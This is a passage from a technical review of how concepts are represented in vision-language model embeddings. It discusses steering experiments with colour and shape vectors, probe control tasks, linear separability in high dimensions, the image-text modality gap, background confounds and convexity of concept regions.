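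*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed through a dormant pathway of this kind, and that other researchers replied that this may not happen often in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* argues that moving a network's state outside its normal range is harmless if the later layers treat the new state as they would a natural one, but harmful if it triggers behaviour that the network would not otherwise show.

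Spurious effects are hard to tell from genuine ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a changed state if its Mahalanobis distance from the normal states exceeds 2, and treats it as suspicious if the change also has a sizeable effect on the output. Without rescaling, this threshold would flag almost everything, because natural states in 3,584 dimensions are usually about 60 units from their mean. It also can't distinguish a spurious effect from a successful but unusual intervention. In a more controlled test, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds artificial pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so the researchers know which interventions are misleading and can check whether a detector finds them.

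Steering is therefore better evidence when the change is no larger than natural differences between inputs, comparable changes in other directions have little effect, and the rest of the model's answer stays intact.

### Steering colours and shapes

Savietto and colleagues came closer to meeting these conditions in their study of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They took their concept vectors from the projector's output, where the picture enters the language model. For the centroids, they drew 2,916 pictures, each of a single coloured shape on a white background, one for each combination of six colours, six shapes and 81 positions. They trained the probes on scenes with many shapes.

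To make a model see colour B instead of colour A, they changed each image vector h as follows:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B$$

The formula removes the component along A and adds the same amount along B. If A is the red direction (1, 0, 0) and B is the blue direction (0, 1, 0), the vector (4, 1, 7) becomes (0, 5, 7). The size of the change depends on the picture's original red component, so the formula doesn't need a multiplier such as ten. If the two directions overlap, the replacement is incomplete. With a cosine of 0.5 between red and blue, half of the original red component would remain.

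The researchers tested this on 60 photographs, ten for each colour. For each photograph, they steered the model toward each of the other five colours and counted a trial as successful if the model named the new colour. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue, and its writing was still fluent.

A second test used drawings and vectors for all 36 combinations of colour and shape. An attempt to turn a red square into a blue triangle succeeded only if the model reported the blue triangle, stopped reporting the red square and still reported an unrelated third object. For a third kind of vector, the regularised probe, the researchers kept only the ten directions in which the 36 probe vectors varied most. Ten are enough if colour and shape combine freely, because six colours need only five dimensions and so do six shapes. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen, InternVL and Gemma,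 in that order.

| Vector | Colours in photographs | Colour-shape pairs in drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7 / 61.1 / 3.7 | 0.0 / 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Regularised probe | 32.2 / 92.0 / 16.3 | 44.2 / 46.8 / 17.9 |
| Centroid | 84.7 / 88.4 / 95.7 | 78.1 / 35.9 / 75.3 |

The colour probes had identified colours in new drawings with an accuracy of 99.6 to 100%, but their directions hardly affected two of the three models. A probe can therefore identify a concept from an embedding without finding the direction that the model uses. When a probe for colour-shape pairs in Qwen averaged all the image vectors equally, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 88.3%, but its steering success rose from 0 to 53.5%.

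The probes' failure suggests that not just any disturbance can change a model's answer, although the probes may have disturbed the models less than the centroids did. It also shows that a failed steering test proves little. The centroids worked in the same models, so those models did use colour, and the probes had found the wrong direction.

Shape was much harder to steer in photographs, where steering with the centroids succeeded in 19.7% of trials in Qwen, 1.1% in InternVL and 25.8% in Gemma. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a drawn square has little in common with a real square object. In Qwen, they could replace a star in 86% of trials but a square in only 1%. A single concept vector can therefore work well for drawings without capturing how the model represents the same property in photographs.

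### The arrangement of the 36 vectors and 100 hues

The 36 colour-shape vectors form 630 pairs, of which 90 share a colour, 90 share a shape and 450 share neither. Pairs that shared a property were clearly more similar than pairs that didn't, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. One would expect this if "red square" were roughly the sum of a red vector and a square vector. If the sum were exact, and the colours and shapes were equally strong and evenly spaced, pairs that shared a property would have a cosine of 0.4 and the others −0.2.

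Savietto and colleagues found this pattern with all their extraction methods, including the probes that steered the models in only 0 to 2% of trials. An orderly geometry therefore does not guarantee that a model uses the directions. The pattern supports the intermediate view only when taken together with the steering results for the centroids.

To study colour in more detail, the researchers computed centroids for 100 hues spaced evenly around a standard colour wheel. The vectors formed a closed loop, with similar hues next to each other and the greens packed closely together. The similarity between two hues' vectors fell steadily as the hues got further apart on the wheel, up to about 90 degrees, and then rose again in places. The three models' similarity tables had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with one another.

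Savietto and colleagues first attribute the clustering of the greens to the language model's vocabulary, but in their conclusion they leave open whether it comes from language. The colour wheel could also contribute, because equal steps around it don't look equally large to people, and many of its greens look similar.

### Overlap and errors

If the models use these vectors, overlap between them should cause confusion. Savietto and colleagues tested this by asking the models whether, for example, a purple heart was present among 2 to 40 coloured shapes. For each picture, they found the shape whose concept vector was most similar to the target's. They grouped the pictures by this similarity and calculated the accuracy in each group.

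Accuracy fell as similarity rose. When the target was present, the correlation was −0.90 in Qwen and InternVL and −0.97 in Gemma. When it was absent, the correlation was −0.83 in Qwen, −0.88 in InternVL and −0.69 in Gemma. The models tended to miss a target that was present among similar shapes. They also tended to report a target that was absent, such as a purple heart in a picture with a purple star and a blue heart, which is a failure to bind the colors to the right shapes.

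These figures make overlap look like a better predictor than it is, because they describe averages over groups of pictures, which hide most of the variation between individual answers. Similarity also depended mainly on whether two objects shared a colour or shape, so a rule that needs no embeddings, such as "search is harder when another object shares a property with the target", would probably predict much the same errors. The study's conclusion also reports correlations stronger than 0.83 in magnitude, but Gemma's is −0.69.

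The other task avoids the second problem because it used only colours. The models saw 4 to 12 coloured squares and had to choose the one closest to a given colour. The researchers measured confidence by how far the score of the chosen answer exceeded the average score of the others. They compared this with how far the chosen colour's similarity to the given colour exceeded the average similarity of the others. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.84 when similarity was measured with concept vectors, and 0.60 to 0.66 when it was measured by distance on the colour wheel. The vectors were hardly better than the colour wheel at predicting which square a model would choose (74.6%, 70.9% and 69.6% for the three models, against 72.3%, 71.6% and 67.1%).

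These results are correlational, and the researchers didn't test whether moving two vectors apart reduced the errors. The results still qualify the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a network can compute a poorly separated feature without error. A model may recognise each colour perfectly when it appears alone and still confuse similar objects when it handles many at once.

### When the language model ignores what the encoder separates

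*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared image encoders with complete vision-language models built on them. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a classifier trained on ImageNet. A projector connected each one to the language model Vicuna. Only the projector was trained further, so the encoder inside each model was identical to the encoder on its own.

Three of their six tasks were to pick which of four marked points in a second picture matched a point in the first. The match could be the same part of another animal or object (semantic correspondence), the same spot in another view of a scene (low-level matching), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (affordance). The other three were to judge which of two objects was closer to the camera, which of two paintings matched the style of a third, and which of several pictures showed a different object.

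The complete models answered in text. To test an encoder alone, the researchers usually compared its embeddings and chose the most similar option, without any training. For distance from the camera, they trained a network on top of the encoder. They also gave the complete models blank pictures to see how well the models would do by guessing. The table gives the average accuracy over the four encoders, in percent.

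| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Low-level matching | 25 | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Affordance | 25 | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Distance from the camera | 50 | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Art style | 50 | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Different object | 32.5 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

In most tasks, the complete models did little better with the picture than without it. DINOv2 was the best encoder in five tasks, but the complete model built on it was never the best. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders had been trained further as part of the complete model.

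The comparison somewhat favours the encoders. When testing them on the matching tasks, the researchers located the marked points and supplied the rule for comparing them, while the complete model had to find the letters in the picture, understand the question and work out what to compare. The complete model's low scores could therefore come from several parts of the process.

Further tests pointed to the language model. The researchers could still read the relevant information from the image vectors in the projector and in most of the language model's layers. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on nearly all tasks. In the matching tasks, it also made the model attend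 more to the marked points.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise found that visual information survives in the language model. The information useful for outlining objects (segmentation) increased over the first two-thirds of the layers and then fell steeply. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), Liu and colleagues improved the answers of several model families without any training by highlighting the parts of the picture that deeper layers attended to. The improvement is evidence that the models had registered the relevant parts but underused them.

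### Things with and without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that these models use a visual difference mainly when they can put it into words. They tested newer models, including Qwen3-VL, on points with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and points without one, such as a joint in its frame. They scored both the models' own answers and the answers obtained by directly comparing image vectors in the best layer of the language model. When the largest Qwen model they tested could reason in writing, its answers scored 65.3% on named points, almost as high as the 68.6% from its vectors. On unnamed points, its answers scored 47.9%, compared with 61.6% from its vectors.

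The contrast was stronger for drawings. The smallest Qwen model matched unfamiliar squiggles correctly in 29.0% of trials when it answered directly, while answers read from its vectors were correct in 74.2%. For familiar shapes such as stars, written reasoning brought the model's accuracy to 97.3%, close to the 100% from its vectors.

To see how the models process familiar shapes, Shahgir and colleagues converted the image vectors at each layer into the word the model would produce from them. In Gemma, the vector for a star gave unrelated words up to about layer 30, then approximate descriptions such as "pointed", and from about layer 34 it gave the word "star". Familiar shapes also shared fewer of these words with one another than squiggles did, so their vocabularies were better separated.

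The researchers then trained the small Qwen model to give the squiggles arbitrary names, but not to compare pictures. Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with ordinary words such as "cup", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters. The words for different squiggles also became more distinct, more so with the names that improved accuracy most.

However, the most accurate model did not have the clearest separation. Direct training on 1,000 pairs of squiggle pictures raised accuracy on new squiggles to 98.7%, but the words for different squiggles overlapped more than they did after training with ordinary names. The model also matched simple mazes, which it had never seen in training, with up to 99.4% accuracy. It had apparently learned to compare the shapes without naming them.

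Cats and dogs have common names, so a model is more likely to use its encoder's separation of them than of two unnamed shapes. But a model that identifies an animal may still fail to recall what its language model knows about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues point out that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built from. They argue that to answer a factual question about a picture, a model must first represent what the picture shows and then recall the facts about it.

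### Whose understanding a separation in the encoder shows

On the intermediate view, separation in the same encoder can be evidence of different things, depending on the rest of the model. CLIP uses any difference that affects which caption scores highest. In the models that Fu and colleagues built, a language model receives the same image embeddings but may answer as if the difference weren't there. In that case, the separation is evidence of what the encoder can discriminate, but not of what the complete model understands.

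Part of the ability credited to the encoder lies in the researchers' procedure of choosing two points and comparing their embeddings. DINOv2's high score on matching ears means that its embeddings make the answer easy to find, but the model cannot answer the question on its own.

The intermediate view differs from the purely geometric one because it requires the model to use the separation. Crediting the complete model with whatever it could use after a little training would abandon that requirement. Fu and colleagues showed that a few thousand examples can make a large difference, but under this more generous standard, a model would count as understanding a distinction even while it gave the same answers as it would to a blank picture.

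Weak separation in the encoder is also poor evidence about the complete model. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced the exchange of information among image vectors in three models with CLIP encoders. The language model largely compensated for the loss, so two things the encoder barely separates may still become distinct before the model answers.

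## Whether separation can appear without the concept having been learned

The embeddings of cats and dogs can lie apart even if a model has learned nothing about either animal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two small sets of points. Pictures of cats and dogs also differ in their pixels before any model processes them. The gap between images and texts, the frequency of a concept and the usual background of an animal can all add to the distance. Researchers can check for each of these causes with a different control.

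### The number of dimensions

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover calculated how often a flat boundary can split a set of points into two groups. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. If someone labels N such points A or B at random in d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate the two groups in the following share of cases, as *Linear separability* (2015) gives it:

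$$F(N,d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \le d+1 \\ \dfrac{1}{2^{N-1}} \displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{i} & \text{if } N > d+1 \end{cases}$$

A straight line can separate three points in a plane under all eight labellings. With four points, it can do so under 14 of the 16 labellings, a share of (1 + 3 + 3)/8. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other, which is the XOR pattern. Cover and Efron trace the geometric result behind the count to Jakob Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826.

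The first line of the formula follows from counting equations and unknowns. A flat boundary in d dimensions has d weights and one constant. Requiring a score of exactly +1 for every A and −1 for every B gives N equations with d + 1 unknowns, and these have a solution as long as there are no more equations than unknowns. GPT-OSS, one of the language models that Ponde and colleagues tested, has 2,880 dimensions, so 200 of its embeddings give 200 equations with 2,881 unknowns. A flat boundary can therefore separate hateful tweets from the others, but it can also separate tweets with an odd number of letters from those with an even number, or any two groups chosen by coin toss.

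The share of separable labellings drops abruptly around 5,762 points, twice the number of unknowns, where it equals one half. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives a bell-curve approximation under which a boundary exists for 99.98% of the labellings of 5,500 points but for only about 0.1% of the labellings of 6,000. In 50 dimensions, a boundary would exist for fewer than one in a billion labellings of 200 points, so a perfect split there would be informative. Real embeddings can break the condition of general position. For example, no boundary can separate two copies of the same picture that have different labels.

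As a control, researchers can test the boundary on new examples, where a boundary fitted to random labels will be right about half the time. They can also shuffle the labels and fit the boundary again, as in a permutation test. If a boundary can fit the shuffled labels perfectly too, a perfect fit to the original examples is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

High accuracy on new examples rules out a chance fit, but not a trivial cause. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) proves that two clouds of embeddings with different means become separable with high probability once the space has enough dimensions. The proof requires, among other things, that the coordinates vary independently and that the total variance stays bounded. Even when the total variance isn't bounded, many small differences can add up to a similar separation. In the earlier example of two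 almost perfectly separable clouds in 2,880 dimensions, a difference of only 0.11 in each coordinate would account for the distance of 6 between the centroids. Differences this small could be due to the camera that took the photos as easily as to the animal in them.

### Control tasks for probes

Accuracy on new examples can also mislead if those examples share something with the old ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and keeping that tag wherever the word occurred. "The" might be tagged as a plural noun in every sentence. Grammatical information in the embeddings cannot help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising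 each word's tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task. On the control task, however, the probe with 1,000 hidden units learns an arbitrary assignment of tags almost as well as it learns the real one, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the embeddings. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between two layers of ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

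A control task for pictures could use several photographs of each of 100 cats and 100 dogs. The researcher would give each animal a random label, train the probe on those labels, and test it on new photographs of the same animals. If the probe did nearly as well as it does with the labels "cat" and "dog", its success with the real labels might come from recognising individual animals. Testing it on animals absent from the training pictures would rule out this explanation more directly.

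*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, oversimplifies when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the embeddings encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve a control task without any learned parameters, by returning the tag each word had in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 20% of the words, the table is right 96% of the time. A high score on the control task therefore does not require a powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control scores dropped substantially when the embeddings came from a model with random weights. The scores depend on the embeddings as well as on the probe, so low selectivity may only mean that the embeddings make individual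 words easy to identify.

### Order that the pictures already contain

A model with random weights is also the control for separation that comes from the input. It has learned nothing, but it still tends to produce similar outputs for similar pictures, so it can preserve differences among the pixels. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this control to study a demanding kind of separation, which involves the whole arrangement of categories rather than a single pair.

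They call it hierarchical angular separation. Consider a tree in which labradors and corgis are kinds of dog, and dogs are a kind of mammal. The property holds if every category u that has subcategories is more similar to each subcategory v than to any category w on another branch:

$$\cos(h_u, h_v) > \cos(h_u, h_w)$$

Here h is the concept embedding of a category, and the comparison excludes categories that contain u, such as "mammal" when u is "dog".

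To measure how far a model falls short, the researchers find the cosine between a category and its least similar subcategory. The violation percentage is the share of categories on other branches whose cosine with that category is at least as high. Suppose "dog" has a cosine of 0.80 with "labrador", 0.70 with "corgi", 0.72 with "cat", 0.50 with "horse", 0.20 with "car" and 0.10 with "boat". Of the four categories on other branches, only "cat" reaches 0.70, so the violation percentage is 25%. To limit the effect of outliers, the researchers ignore roughly the least similar 5% of subcategories.

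They applied the measure to 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, using the noun hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words. For images, they averaged the embeddings within each category. They also repeated every measurement after shuffling the most specific categories among the positions in the hierarchy, to see what percentage they would get if the embeddings did not match it.

| Image embeddings | Violations (%) | Violations with shuffled hierarchy (%) |
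|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained CLIP encoder | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Trained CLIP encoder | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Random noise | 76.0 | 76.3 |

The untrained encoder violates the property about half as often as it does when the hierarchy is shuffled, and only slightly more often than the raw pixels do. It therefore approximately satisfies the property, although it has learned nothing about animals or vehicles. Five other encoder designs gave similar results before training, with 27.6 to 29.6% violations. Nguyen and colleagues do not establish why the pixels reflect the hierarchy. One possible reason is that related categories share colours and settings. For example, boats and ships both appear on blue water.

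The large fall from about 28% to 3% shows that training clearly improved the arrangement, but the arrangement already partly followed the hierarchy before training. A researcher who measured only the trained encoder might therefore credit all of its order to learning.

The same study found that random noise can get an excellent score when the averages being compared share pictures. If the average for "dog" includes the same labrador pictures as the average for "labrador", the two averages are similar whatever the embeddings contain. Noise had only 1.2% violations in this setup, fewer than trained CLIP. The researchers therefore split each category's pictures in half and compared averages from different halves. Violations then rose to 76% for noise but stayed at 2.8% for CLIP.

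### How the order of the pictures reaches the words

CLIP's text embeddings follow the hierarchy only after training. "Labrador" shares no more letters with "dog" than with many unrelated words, and the untrained text encoder had far more violations of the hierarchy than the untrained image encoder. The untrained text encoder still places "cat" and "dog" at different points, because different inputs give different outputs. Placing both names sensibly relative to "mammal" and "car" is therefore evidence of learning, but the distance between them alone is not.

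To explain where this order comes from, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified form of training, in which the image embeddings stay fixed and only the text embeddings change. Each picture has one caption, which can name its category at any level, so a picture of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal". With a simplified contrastive loss, the best embedding for the word "dog" points in the direction

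$$\bar{z}_{dog} - \xi\,\bar{z}$$

where $\bar{z}_{dog}$ is the average embedding of the pictures with the caption "dog", $\bar{z}$ is the average of all pictures and ξ is a positive number that depends on how common the caption is. The word "dog" thus moves toward the centre of the dog pictures and away from the average picture. If the image averages of "dog", "labrador" and "car" are in the right order, the three words tend to end up in the same order.

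The theorem formalizes this tendency as a bound. For each category, the percentage of violations among the words is at most the percentage of outside categories that violate, or nearly violate, the order among the pictures. The proof assumes that each caption covers its subcategories evenly and that the shift away from the average picture is small. For CLIP's loss, it also assumes a strong penalty on long embeddings.

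The theorem assumes a small shift, but that assumption failed for all three image encoders the researchers checked, so its guarantee doesn't apply to them. The researchers therefore directly calculated the best text embeddings under the simplified loss. With trained CLIP's image averages, 9.6% of the comparisons among words violated the order, about three times the rate for the images. Shuffling the higher-level captions among the pictures raised the rate for words to 54%. The order therefore carries over to the words, though imperfectly, and depends on which captions accompany which pictures.

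With image averages from the untrained encoder, the calculation gave 27.1% violations among the words and 25.6% among the images. Words can therefore acquire a rough hierarchy from the pixels alone, as long as the captions match the pictures. So for images, only the separation beyond the untrained baseline is evidence of learning. For text, a sensible arrangement shows that the model has learned something, but perhaps only which words go with pictures that look alike.

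### The gap between images and texts

The distance between two concept embeddings can also reflect whether they come from images or text. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied CLIP's embeddings of COCO photographs and captions before they are scaled to length one. The images formed one thin ellipsoidal shell (a stretched sphere) and the captions formed another, with neither centred on the origin. Two of the 512 numbers in an embedding were enough to distinguish every image from every caption.

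The distance from the origin to the centre of the image shell is 0.94 times the typical distance from that centre to an image. The average cosine between two arbitrary photographs should therefore be about 0.94²/(0.94² + 1), or 0.47. A cat picture whose cosine with its caption was 0.30, as in the earlier example, would be closer to most unrelated photographs than to that caption.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for this modality gap. Contrastive training does not remove it automatically, because lowering every image-caption cosine by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. According to the formula that Nguyen and colleagues derived, training also moves each word's embedding away from the average picture.

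Levi and Gilboa suggest that the gap is useful because a common kind of picture can have an unusual caption, or the reverse, and separate regions let the model place the two differently. To support this, they shifted the image shell toward and away from the origin and compared how typical the images were among images with how typical the captions were among captions. The two distributions matched best near the shell's actual position. This is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't establish that the gap arose because it is useful.

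A small example shows how the gap distorts comparisons. Let the first of three numbers stand for the medium and the other two for the animal:

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Cat picture | (1, 1, 0) |
| Dog picture | (1, 0, 1) |
| The word "cat" | (−1, 1, 0) |
| The word "dog" | (−1, 0, 1) |

The cosine distance from the cat picture is 0.5 to the dog picture, 1 to the word "cat" and 1.5 to the word "dog". Distance alone would make the cat picture seem more closely related to dogs than to the word "cat". Comparing concepts within one medium, or subtracting each medium's average first, controls for the effect of the medium. After the subtraction, the cat picture and the word "cat" coincide.

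### Common and rare concepts

Even when images are compared only with images, how common a theme is still affects where its images lie. CLIP's loss penalises the model for matching a picture with another picture's caption, even if the caption fits, and this happens most often with common themes. Levi and Gilboa argue that the model reduces this penalty by placing common themes near the average embedding for their medium, where they are moderately similar to everything. Rare themes cause fewer of these mismatches and can lie further out.

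Their evidence for this is indirect, since it doesn't include a count of how often each theme occurs in CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released. They define the conformity of an embedding as its average cosine with all the others in a collection, and find a correlation of 0.9998 between conformity and the embedding's cosine with the collection's average. For vectors of similar length, however, this correlation follows almost entirely from arithmetic, however frequent the themes are. A more relevant finding is that pictures with high conformity showed everyday scenes, while those with low conformity often showed distinctive people or objects.

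If the argument is right, how common a concept is can considerably affect its measured separation. Suppose two common concepts each lie at 30 degrees to the average embedding and two rare ones at 60 degrees, and that the concepts in each pair deviate from the average in perpendicular directions. The cosine between the two concepts in a pair is then the square of the cosine of their angle to the average, which gives a cosine distance of 0.25 for the common pair and 0.75 for the rare pair. The rare concepts appear three times as far apart, although the model distinguishes both pairs in the same way.

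Removing the component along the average embedding corrects this, and both distances become 1. Researchers can also compare only concepts that are equally close to the average. A general correction for frequency would be unreliable, because the word embeddings discussed earlier showed the opposite effect, with lower cosines between more frequent words.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

The last cause is a cue that accompanies the concept in the pictures. If every cow in a collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, an encoder that responded only to the ground would produce two clean clusters, which the researcher could easily label "cow" and "camel". Contrastive training rewards this response because green ground helps match a picture with a caption about a cow.

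The controls described so far would not reveal the mistake. New photographs from the same collection have the same backgrounds. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the ground as well as with the animal. A trained encoder may also distinguish grass from sand better than an untrained one, so the separation can exceed the untrained baseline. Both concepts are in the same medium and may be equally common, so controlling for medium and frequency may not help either.

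Swapping the backgrounds is the control that works. Suppose an encoder represents each picture with two numbers. The first represents the animal and averages −a for cows and a for camels. The second represents the background and averages −b for grass and b for sand. Each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher computes the cow and camel centroids from ordinary pictures, then assigns pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass to the nearest centroid. The table shows the results for three such encoders.

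| Encoder | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds | Distance between the animals' centroids on the same background |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 3 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 1 |
| a = 3, b = 3 | over 99.9% | 50% | 6 |
| a = 3, b = 0.5 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 6 |

The encoders seem equally good on ordinary pictures. When the background dominates, cows on sand fall among the camels, and nearly all the distance of 6.1 between the original centroids came from the background. When the two cues are equally strong, the animals are as far apart on the same background as in the best encoder, but accuracy is only 50% because the centroids mixed the animal with the background. This result is easier to misread, since the low accuracy could suggest that the encoder doesn't distinguish the animals at all. Researchers therefore need all four combinations of animal and background to measure each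 difference while holding the other constant.

A small difference between the animals on the same background does not prove that the encoder lacks the concept. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can compute a feature without error and still represent it with only a small difference. The next step is to train a probe on pictures in which each animal appears equally often on grass and sand, and to test it on new ones. With a = 0.5 in the example, the best boundary would be right about 69% of the time.

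When a researcher swaps backgrounds by cutting out a cow and pasting it onto a beach, the picture may have sharp edges or mismatched lighting, which could move the embedding. Pasting the same cow onto a different field shows how much of the movement comes from the editing. Real photographs of cows on beaches don't have these editing flaws but are harder to collect in large numbers.

Shared backgrounds can bring concepts closer together too, as water did for boats and elephants in some of the models that Mikriukov and colleagues examined. Backgrounds might also explain part of the order that Nguyen and colleagues found in raw pixels. Repeating their measurement on objects cut out from their backgrounds would help show how much.

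### What remains after the controls

Suppose the cow and camel clusters pass all these checks: the boundary works for new animals, the untrained encoder does much worse, the distance doesn't depend on medium or frequency, and images still cluster by animal when the backgrounds change. Training has then produced a feature that distinguishes cows from camels even on new backgrounds. This is good evidence of discrimination, and some evidence of recognition, because the encoder represents a cow on a beach much like a cow in a field.

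The feature may still differ from the one people have in mind. Camels in photographs often wear saddles, and cows often have black and white patches. An encoder that responded only to saddles and patches would pass all of these tests, and would fail only on images such as an unsaddled camel or a plain brown cow.

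## What cluster structure would mark a distinct concept

A feature that separates cows from camels on any background could still be detecting the cows' patches and the camels' saddles. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, a study of the brain's visual areas, defines a visual concept as any set of images that share some attribute. Pictures of saddled animals are a concept under that definition, so any separation that passes the earlier checks would count as a separation of concepts. The question is harder if "concept" means what people have in mind when they say "cow" or "camel". Two clouds of points could then be two concepts, two sorts of picture, or two mixtures of several things, and the gap between them isn't enough to tell which.

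### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory treats concepts as regions of a space, proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions. Natural concepts are roughly those that many languages have a common word for and that people learn with little instruction. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues summarise his reasons in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). If whatever lies between two dogs is also a dog, a learner can generalise from a few examples. Convex regions also result when people assign each thing to the category with the nearest prototype, or typical example. Gärdenfors was describing the spaces behind human similarity judgements, so whether concepts also form convex regions in a model's embeddings has to be tested.

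A region is convex in the ordinary sense if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. But the embeddings of real pictures may lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between the embeddings of two cat pictures could leave that surface and pass through points that no picture produces. Tětková and colleagues therefore also measured graph convexity. They connected each embedding to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these connections between two examples of a concept. The pair's score is the share of intermediate points on the path that belong to the concept. A directly connected pair scores 1, and a pair with no path scores 0. The graph convexity score is the average over many pairs.

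For example, suppose seven pictures are spaced evenly on a circle and each is connected to its two nearest neighbours. If four cats come first and three dogs follow, every shortest path between two cats runs through cats only, the same holds for dogs, and the score is 1. If the fourth cat and the first dog swap places, the order becomes cat, cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog. Three of the six pairs of cats then score 1. The pair on either side of the first dog scores 0, as does the pair whose shortest path runs through the other two dogs. The shortest path between the last pair runs through one cat and one dog, so that pair scores 0.5. The average is 0.58 for cats and 0.50 for dogs, or 0.54 overall. The average over all possible arrangements of four cats and three dogs is 0.53, so the second arrangement scores about the same as chance. With many pictures and C concepts, random labels score about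 1/C.

To measure ordinary convexity, Tětková and colleagues take ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between two embeddings, feed them into the remaining layers and count how many receive the concept's label. A crescent-shaped region can be convex along the graph but not along straight lines, and the reverse can be true of a region made of two separate clumps. Every invertible linear change of coordinates preserves ordinary convexity, but such changes don't always preserve cosine distance, and graph convexity is preserved only by changes that keep all distances in proportion.

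The study covered one model for each of five kinds of data: ImageNet photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, movement recordings from wrist sensors and microscope pictures of blood cells. None of the models combined images with text. Convexity was well above chance in all five models and generally rose further after fine-tuning (continued training with category labels).

Part of this result is guaranteed. Tětková and colleagues define each region by the labels the model assigns, not by the true categories. In the last layer, each label's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so if "cat" has the highest score at both ends of a line, it has the highest score everywhere in between. All 1,000 ImageNet regions in that layer are therefore perfectly convex in the ordinary sense, even in the model without fine-tuning, where a linear classifier labelled only 46.8% of the photographs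 correctly. Likewise, a flat boundary that separates tweets labelled by coin toss leaves a convex region on each side. Graph convexity is more informative because it isn't guaranteed, and random labels score poorly on it.

Gärdenfors's claim about learning implies that a model should learn a category more easily if it is already convex. Tětková and colleagues compared each category's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards, the share of its examples that the model labelled correctly. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for ordinary convexity, each with a margin of 0.06. Convexity therefore accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in recall, although Tětková and colleagues call the association strong. Both correlations also combine categories from all five kinds of data, whose convexity scores are not directly comparable.

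Even a high convexity score would not identify the concept. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so if the regions for "camel" and "saddled" are convex, the region for "saddled camel" is too. A low score is evidence against a category made of scattered pieces, such as "cat or lorry", but the test can't detect a category that is too narrow, such as "saddled camel".

### Features shared by images and words

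If a cluster represents cats and not just a sort of picture, the word "cat" should activate the same feature as the photographs. But almost all the features that Papadimitriou and colleagues extracted with sparse autoencoders responded to only one medium. They measured this with a modality score:

$$\frac{\text{average activation for images}}{\text{average activation for images} + \text{average activation for texts}}$$

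A feature scores 1 if only images activate it and 0 if only texts do. The split between images and texts was even clearer when the researchers gave more weight to the features the autoencoders used most.

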